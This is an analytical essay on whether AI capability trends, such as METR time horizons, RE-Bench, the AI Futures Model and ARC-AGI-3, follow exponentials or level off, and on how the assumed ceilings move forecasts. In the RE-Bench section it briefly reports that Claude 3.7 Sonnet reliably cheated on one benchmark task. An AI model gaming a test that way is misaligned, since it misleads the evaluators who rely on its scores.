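*tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length, which gives a 20% success rate on tasks of about twelve and a half hours. The curve is an average over tasks that differ a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

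This logistic curve relates pass rate to task length, and its top is fixed at 1 because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The horizon is a task length, so it has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that a system able to do everything a human expert can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. Before such a system arrived, the trend would have to rise faster than any exponential, approaching a vertical asymptote at a particular date instead of leveling off at a maximum.

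### Why METR fitted an exponential

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date, so a straight line on the plot means exponential growth. In the 2025 paper, the horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which METR later revised to 92 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms (R² ≥ 0.96). Linear and hyperbolic growth both fitted badly.

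METR had only 12 models and the fit was already so good that it saw no reason to add a ceiling. On its web page, METR warns that a logistic curve fitted only to its left side can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

A logistic curve for the horizon can be written as h = E / (1 + E/L), where E is the exponential that the curve follows at first and L is the ceiling. In the table, E doubles every seven months.

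| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 28 | 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 42 | 32 | 27.6 | 12.3 |
| 56 | 128 | 78.0 | 17.3 |

The best models of mid-2025 were near the second row. One of the three curves levels off at 20 hours and another rises without limit, but in that row the three differ by less than 10%, which is much less than the error on any one model's horizon.

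### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses least squares to fit a logistic curve, including its ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. If this fit is right, growth had already begun to slow by the time the paper came out.

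They say METR, by contrast, had found an inflection point far in the future. METR's appendix on curve fits gives no such date, at least in the version that includes o3.

The single curve is the weaker half of the paper. The better argument is about where the exponential came from. Ge and colleagues split a model's horizon into a base part, which comes from training on more data with larger models, and a reasoning part, which comes from training models to work through problems step by step. The two multiply:

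h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, and the γs set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, r is 0. When fitted to METR's task results, the base curve has its midpoint on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

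So the long exponential may have had two successive drivers, first scaling, until it became too expensive, and then reasoning. Anyone who extends METR's line is then betting, perhaps unknowingly, that another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time to continue the trend. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but point out that nothing guarantees the next one and that the horizon data can't settle the matter.

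They also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The logarithm of a logistic curve rises at a steady slope until about its midpoint and is then nearly flat. Multiplying curves adds their logarithms, so the product's growth rate at any time is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet passed their midpoints. With three curves, growth starts at three times the rate of a single curve, slows to two times, then one, and then nearly stops. Partway through, the product could look a lot like an exponential.

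The theorem is hard to apply to METR's record, though, because the growth rate of a product like this can only fall, and the measured rate rose. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's early-2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The fitted two-part model can produce a speed-up because reasoning switches on partway through, but then the evidence for a plateau rests on the fitted midpoints rather than the theorem.

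### What later models scored

The paper puts the midpoint of its single curve at 6 June 2025, when the curve is at half its ceiling. METR measured 92 minutes for o3 that April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 that July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at the midpoint, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. The last column below is reconstructed from that midpoint and ceiling, along with METR's measurement of 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024.

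| Model | Released | Measured 50% horizon | Reconstructed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 | 3.2 |

The figures for the two Claude models are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is well above where the curve flattens.

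METR added Opus 4.5 to its web page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Its time horizon of five hours was already above the fitted ceiling, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. METR revised its task suite in January, so the horizons before and after aren't strictly on the same scale. But the revision barely changed the long-run trend. METR (2026) gives doubling times of 195.8 days with the old suite and 196.5 with the new one.

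Part of the trouble was the unit used to measure errors. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. The single curve in the February paper minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, and on that measure it fits much better than METR's exponential, with a typical miss of about 5 minutes against 18. But a miss of a few minutes is trivial for GPT-5 and enormous for an early model, and this measure counts both the same. The reconstructed curve puts GPT-2's horizon at about a fifth of a millisecond, whereas METR measured two seconds. That error, a factor of ten thousand, adds practically nothing to the total, so the curve's shape depends almost entirely on the handful of models released since late 2024. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways is unfair.

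The two-part model doesn't have this flaw, because it was fitted to successes and failures on the tasks. Its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, when METR's seven-month trend is at four or five hours. By then both parts have passed their midpoints, so each can grow less than twofold from there, and the projection as a whole less than fourfold. That puts the plateau below 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is above that too, but only by a factor of about two, and errors in the human times for very long tasks could be that large.

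### The replies, and what the authors had set out to show

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up were repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off the following year, and repeated United Nations projections that birth rates would fall more slowly in countries where they were declining. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that it ends just when someone analyses it.

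When nobody understands a process, Alexander defaults to Lindy's Law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long as it already has. In the simplest version, the chance that a trend of age A ends within the next T years is T / (A + T). Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress was seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%.

The result depends on a judgment about when the trend began. Ge and colleagues argue that the current one began with reasoning models in September 2024. That made it about 18 months old when the dispute broke out, and the same formula then gives 57%. Alexander is more persuasive in demanding that anyone who forecasts a plateau from an understanding of AI have a model of data-centre growth and algorithmic progress, and be able to explain where existing models go wrong. The February paper names a cause for the slowdown,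 but it gets the date from curve fitting.

The paper said at the outset that it aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". It called continued exponential growth plausible and asked readers to check the competing curves against new data, so it is a bit unfair to treat its curve as a failed prediction. But the paper also says that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, which is a stronger claim than fragility. For the version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, the title changed from a question about a competing hypothesis to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract of that version keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

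They were right about fragility, but the error ran the other way, because the seven-month doubling trend was too slow. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, extended the exponential to the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to a median of 24, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best model was at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

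### Four shapes that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, makes a more careful version of the fragility argument. It replaces METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model of the kind used in educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which METR's curve doesn't allow.

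The author then let ability grow over time in four ways: a straight line (which is METR's exponential), an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. The author scored each on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between the shapes. The author also tried a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite on some date, but the data didn't determine that date, and the estimate stayed where the author's prior had put it.

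These are the forecast dates at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one working month and of 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of automated coding.

| Shape | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
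| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | | almost never | |

The first three differ by ten months on the nearer threshold and by two and a half years on the further one. The S-curve almost never reaches either, because its ceiling is too low. Each interval is calculated as if its curve had the right shape, so none of them accounts for the most important possibility, that the shape is wrong. That error can change the forecast here from "late 2028" to "never". Pimpale's forecast for SWE-bench Verified also left out this possibility.

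A commenter from METR objected that the main analysis left out the oldest models, and guessed that only a straight line or a slightly faster power law would fit everything back to 2019. The author refitted with all the data, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other.

If the past data fit more than one curve, choosing between them requires a reason to expect a particular shape. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the tenfold annual growth in time horizons since 2024 to developers putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning started with little computing power, so the amount could grow quickly for a while. Once it makes up a sizeable share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does, so the analysis expects time horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. This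 forecast does not assume a ceiling. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

### Running out of long tasks

The available tasks limit how high METR can measure, even though its scale has no maximum. The January 2026 revision enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR warned in the same announcement that the newest models already failed relatively few of them.

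Running out of hard tasks widens the error bars on METR's time horizons, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it flattens the curve. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs tasks the model fails in order to estimate it. Opus 4.6 failed so few that the estimate depended on a small number of long tasks. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and refitting the curve, and whenever a resample leaves out some of the failures, the fitted horizon becomes much longer. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a bit less than half the estimate to more than five times it. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

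Faulty tasks also affect time horizons, and how much they do depends on the chosen success rate. Suppose that 5% of tasks at every length are impossible to pass. A system that could do every valid task would pass the other 95%, so its 50% horizon would be unlimited, but it would have no 99% horizon. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report 99% horizons.

Two human attempts at each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert time, so METR has often estimated how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In a comment on the four-shape reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The statistician had also heard that, where both existed, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

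ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much this kind of uncertainty matters. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number would multiply a fitted ceiling by it too, so it can't explain why the 200-minute plateau was wrong. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the trend, but testing for it would take data that METR hasn't released.

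The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In these estimates, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's horizons for GPT-4 Turbo and the first two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 8 and 29 minutes, all fall within that 2-to-30-minute range. An uneven scale can produce a bend in the trend, and a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the trend couldn't tell that the scale had caused it.

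METR replaced much of its task suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results that include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is much less certain than the two hours METR measured for GPT-5.

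Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few open-ended tasks to fit a curve, with or without a ceiling, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

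## Ceilings inside forecasts of automated coding: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Forecasters also build asymptotes into larger models, including models of when AI will do all of a company's programming. The AI Futures Project has published two of these. AI 2027, from April 2025, used a logistic curve to estimate when a benchmark would saturate and assumed a maximum score of about 2.0, which had almost no effect on the final forecast. The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, models the share of coding tasks that AI can do with a logistic curve that levels off at 105%. Changing that ceiling can move the projected date by most of a year, and there is little evidence for choosing its value.

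### RE-Bench and its assumed maximum

The April 2025 model supported AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies build superhuman AI within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The system must also be cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget pays for 30 copies per human engineer.

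AI 2027's timelines forecast uses two methods. One extends METR's trend in time horizons. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when models saturate RE-Bench and adds time for everything in real work that the benchmark doesn't cover. Lifland put more weight on the second.

RE-Bench has seven tasks like those that engineers at AI companies do, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Each task has a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. The median human run scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best model in April 2025 scored about 0.6.

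METR, which made the benchmark, had estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each task. The midpoints of those ranges average 1.67, the same ceiling that Pimpale's team used. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as 1.5 to be sure it was attainable. A score of 1.5 is better than about 95% of human runs, and roughly what they thought the best human would average.

AI 2027 estimated the date of saturation by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores. Rather than fitting the curve's ceiling to the data, it drew the ceiling at random from a normal distribution centred on 2.0 (standard deviation 0.25). This gives a 9% chance that the ceiling is below METR's average of 1.67, and a 2% chance that it is below 1.5, in which case the curve never reaches saturation. The fit put saturation in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

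As a rough check using later scores, the table shows when a logistic curve through the best scores at the start and end of 2025 (0.61 and 1.13) reaches 1.5.

| Assumed ceiling | Date the curve reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | September 2026 |
| 2.00 | October 2026 |
| 1.75 | December 2026 |
| 1.67 | February 2027 |
| 1.55 | September 2027 |
| 1.50 | never |

Using METR's 1.67 instead of 2.0 moves the forecast date four months later. As with the SWE-bench Verified forecasts, the ceiling has a large effect only when it is very close to the threshold.

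### Where the AI 2027 date came from

After saturation, the method adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the job. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made separate estimates. The table gives the medians.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
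| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

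The model then shortens the total, on the assumption that AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for RE-Bench saturation, but their medians are about four years apart, so the difference must come from the later steps. Lifland's median is 44 months after the forecast was published. If RE-Bench saturated during 2026, as the fit indicated, reaching saturation would take 9 to 20 of those months, and crossing the gaps would take the rest.

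The gaps also add far more uncertainty than the ceiling does. Lifland's 80% interval for the first gap alone runs from 2 months to 12 years, while a plausible change in the ceiling shifts the forecast by half a year. Even a bug in the code for research speed-ups moved the median by about nine months.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The critique's most damaging point about RE-Bench was that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of saturation dates by hand. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031.

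In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that the write-up hadn't been fully clear, and added a sentence saying that the curve informed the dates but didn't alone determine them. It denied having implied that the curve alone determined them, pointing out that the forecasters' dates visibly differed from the curve's and from each other. But it "basically" agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench section had no point, and attributed this largely to time pressure. The ceiling of 2.0 could therefore influence the published forecast only through the forecasters' judgment.

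titotal also objected to guessing the ceiling at all. When titotal let the fitting procedure choose it, the resulting curve put RE-Bench scores already close to their maximum. titotal didn't believe this result, and offered it as a demonstration that fitting a logistic curve can't identify the ceiling until scores are well past the midpoint. The reply defended the guess as a reasonable judgment based on METR's estimates and human experts' scores.

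Scores since then support the guess. A ceiling just above 0.6 would have proved too low by almost a factor of two within the year, while a ceiling of 2.0 remained possible. But titotal was right that the record was too short to determine the ceiling, so estimating it required information from people who knew the tasks.

The third objection was to the claim that changing the upper bound "doesn't change the forecast much". Lifland and Jurkovic had tried only values around 2.0, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added "within this range" to the claim.

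### A curve that levels off at 105%

The project's next model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced on December 31, has no RE-Bench component. It forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, will arrive. The new dates were about three to five years later than the old ones, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before an Automated Coder arrives.

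The model tracks progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The share of coding tasks that AI can do is a logistic function of its logarithm, x:

a(x) = L / (1 + exp(−k(x − x0)))

The default value of L is 1.05, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, calls the number "somewhat arbitrary".

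AI can't do more than 100% of the tasks, so the curve is meaningful only up to a = 1. The AI Futures Project sets the asymptote above 1 so that the curve reaches 1. With an asymptote of exactly 1, humans would always do some important coding tasks better, which the group considers unrealistic.

Setting a(x) to 1 and solving gives the point of full automation:

x = x0 + (1/k) ln(1/(L − 1))

The distance from the midpoint is in units of 1/k. With an asymptote of 1, moving one unit past the midpoint raises the share from 50% to 73%.

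| Asymptote (L) | Units from midpoint to full automation | Share automated one unit before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | never | |
| 1.01 | 4.6 | 98% |
| 1.05 | 3.0 | 92% |
| 1.10 | 2.3 | 86% |
| 1.50 | 0.7 | 64% |

The last column shows the practical effect of the choice of asymptote. With an asymptote just above 1, some tasks remain beyond AI long after it can do nearly everything else. At 1.50, hardly any tasks lag behind in this way, and AI learns the last third of the work all at once. The group's argument is a good reason to set the asymptote above 1, but it supports 1.01 and 1.50 equally well.

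### The effect on the date

The asymptote can move the date in either direction, depending on what else the forecaster holds fixed.

In the original version of the model, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons to find the effective compute at which an Automated Coder would arrive. It then made the logistic curve reach 100% at that point and match its estimate of how much AI was already helping. The asymptote affects only the curve's path between those two points. If AI can do 40% of coding tasks today, then halfway to the Automated Coder, measured in x, the share is 90% with an asymptote of 1.01, 82% with 1.05 and 69% with 1.50. More automation along the way speeds up research, so a lower asymptote makes the Automated Coder arrive earlier.

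In mid-2026 the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It now gives this method the most weight. The forecaster enters the current uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the date of full automation from the curve. With this method, a lower asymptote gives a later date.

A simplified version shows by how much. Assume that automated tasks take no time and that people do the rest, so that the uplift is 1/(1 − a). Assume also that x grows steadily. If L is exactly 1, then

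uplift − 1 = a / (1 − a) = exp(k(x − x0))

so the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially forever. With L above 1 it grows faster than that, and its doubling time shrinks as full automation approaches. The AI Futures Project describes the same behaviour in its full model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that the present uplift is 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. An uplift of 2 corresponds to a share of 50%. The table applies his two estimates to the simplified version.

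| Asymptote (L) | Uplift after 6 months | Uplift after 12 months | Months to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.3 | 6.3 | never |
| 1.01 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 34 |
| 1.05 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 23 |
| 1.10 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 20 |
| 1.50 | 3.6 | 21 | 13 |

Lowering the asymptote from 1.05 to 1.01 adds about ten months, and raising it to 1.50 removes about ten. The full model would give somewhat different figures, partly because its uplift stays finite (32 when an Automated Coder arrives, in the median case).

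Six months of data would barely help distinguish these curves. The uplifts in the first column range from 3.3 to 3.6, while Kokotajlo's evidence about the present value ranged from 1.04 (the low end of a METR study) to 4 (the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff). METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the uplift. After a year, an asymptote of 1.50 would be distinguishable, but 1.01 and 1.10 would still be hard to separate.

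### Other inputs that move the date more

The group also offers a simpler model with no asymptote. It assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate, and that an Automated Coder arrives when the uplift reaches 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, this takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which is close to the 23 months in the table for an asymptote of 1.05.

The simpler model replaces the asymptote with a threshold, which is also a guess. Raising the threshold from 20 to the full model's 32 would add three or four months to the wait. But the present uplift matters much more. The wait is 13 months if the uplift is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04, a wider range than varying the asymptote from 1.01 to 1.50 produces.

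In the version based on time horizons, the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before has an even larger effect. METR notes that changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Three months after the model's launch, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also made large revisions, moving Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

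Some evidence suggests that the date doesn't depend heavily on the asymptote. The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. In the time-horizon and revenue methods, a separate trend sets the capability level at which an Automated Coder arrives, so the asymptote can't delay the date as it does in the uplift method. If the asymptote of 1.05 were badly wrong, the uplift method should disagree with the other two.

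However, the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

### An asymptote of exactly 1

Kwa's note presents a rival model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It covers all AI research and development, not only coding, and its logistic curve levels off at exactly 1. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption. The curve never reaches full automation, so the forecast is for 99% automation, with a median date in 2032.

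At 4.6 units after the midpoint, the share reaches 99% if the asymptote is 1 and 100% if it is 1.01. A forecaster who says "99% in 2032, and never 100%" may therefore be describing almost the same curve as one who says "100% in 2032".

Whether the last 1% matters depends on what is being forecast. If speed-up equals 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of work done by AI, human labour goes 100 times as far once AI does 99% of the work. Most of Kwa's simulations gave between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 without ever reaching full automation. A forecast of when AI will transform research therefore needs no asymptote above 1. But a company at 99% would still need its programmers for the remaining tasks, so it would not have an Automated Coder. A forecast of that milestone depends on how the curve ends.

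The sensitivity analysis in the note didn't vary the asymptote. The date of 99% automation depended mostly on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and how much progress is needed to automate more tasks. Kwa put the second parameter (1/k in the notation above) between 1.5 and 4.2. In the middle of that range, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, fivefold a year from software and 2.6-fold a year from computing power, this takes about 13 months.

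This parameter also determines how much the asymptote matters, because the formula for full automation multiplies the two. One unit takes about seven months with Kokotajlo's numbers and 13 with Kwa's. At Kwa's pace, lowering an asymptote from 1.05 to 1.01 would delay full automation by about 21 months, twice the delay in the table. The asymptote therefore matters more in forecasts of slow automation.

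### What evidence could settle it

Experts can estimate the highest possible score on a benchmark by checking its answer key, but they have no similar way to check an asymptote of 1.05, because no observed share can exceed 100%. The asymptote only describes how the curve behaves just below 100%.

Kwa lists several ways to measure the rest of the curve. Researchers could repeat uplift studies over several years, grade records of real coding sessions for success and difficulty, or count how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. These would help establish the share of work that is automated now and how fast automation is progressing. Testing the model on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

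Researchers would have to track progress on the hardest tasks to estimate the asymptote. If the asymptote is 1, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more progress than going from 50% to 90%. If it is 1.05, going from 90% to 99% takes about half as much progress as going from 50% to 90%, and if it is 1.10, about 40% as much. A company could keep a fixed list of its programming work, weighted by importance, and record which items each new model still can't do.

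Such a list would have to be very complete, because the difference between 1.01 and 1.05 concerns only the last few percent of the work. People are most likely to leave out the hardest items, including work that is difficult to describe as a task, which Lifland worried in 2025 about underestimating. The comparison also can't be finished until AI does nearly all of the work, and by then little would be left to forecast.

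## What near-perfect scores leave unmeasured: Humanity's First Exam and ARC-AGI-3

On some benchmarks, models already score within a few percent of 100%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to exactly 100% in November, so an asymptote of 1.00 can be right. But the model that scored 100% scored 70.3% under a different test setup. On Humanity's First Exam, a test of simple questions, models that answer 96–98% correctly on one try score much lower when they have to be right on every try.

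### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and even the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 games that it keeps off the internet.

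The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares a, the number of actions the model took, with h, the number a typical player needed among the people who finished the level. The level score is (h/a)². If h is 10, a model scores 51% with 14 actions and 25% with 20. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human count, so a model that needs more than about 50 actions scores zero. Later levels count more, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total.

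Without limits on the formula, a model that needed half as many actions as the human would score 400%. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating people on a level and caps each game at 100%, so the test's rules set the maximum score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That run scored 98.6%, so no later model can beat it by more than 1.4 points, however much better it plays.

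A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person gets. People can solve all the games in the sense that ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of ten testers finished. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

None of this was apparent from the early scores, which ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% for four leading models at launch. ARC Prize's *Results* table then lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. The rise is steep partly because the scoring rule shrinks low scores by squaring them and has a cut-off that turns slow wins into zeros. Leading models also generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game's rules, so their scores on that game jumped from near zero to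 near the maximum. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tests models in two ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model reasons before it acts.

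| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than triples the score on the Standard harness but adds less than a point with the adapter. More effort apparently helps most when the model has to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game from its own notes. The maximum-effort runs were also the cheapest on both setups, so a plot of score against money spent would slope downward.

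GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, repeated the pattern. It scored 100% with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) and 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

OpenAI's best models on the standard setup scored 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. A logistic curve through those scores levels off at 70.3%. With the adapter, the company's models had already reached 99.9% in September. Three scores are too few to trust the fit, but the comparison shows how much the setup can change the projected ceiling.

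Comparing scores from different setups is just as misleading. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6's standard score and GPT-6's adapter score without marking the change in setup. The apparent gain is 92 points in eight weeks, but about 37 of those points are the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two setups.

A forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores could be for models alone or for models with helper software. In March, ARC Prize excluded helper software from its official scores, with good reason. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers had known what kind of game to expect, and the help they built into the software didn't carry over to the other game.

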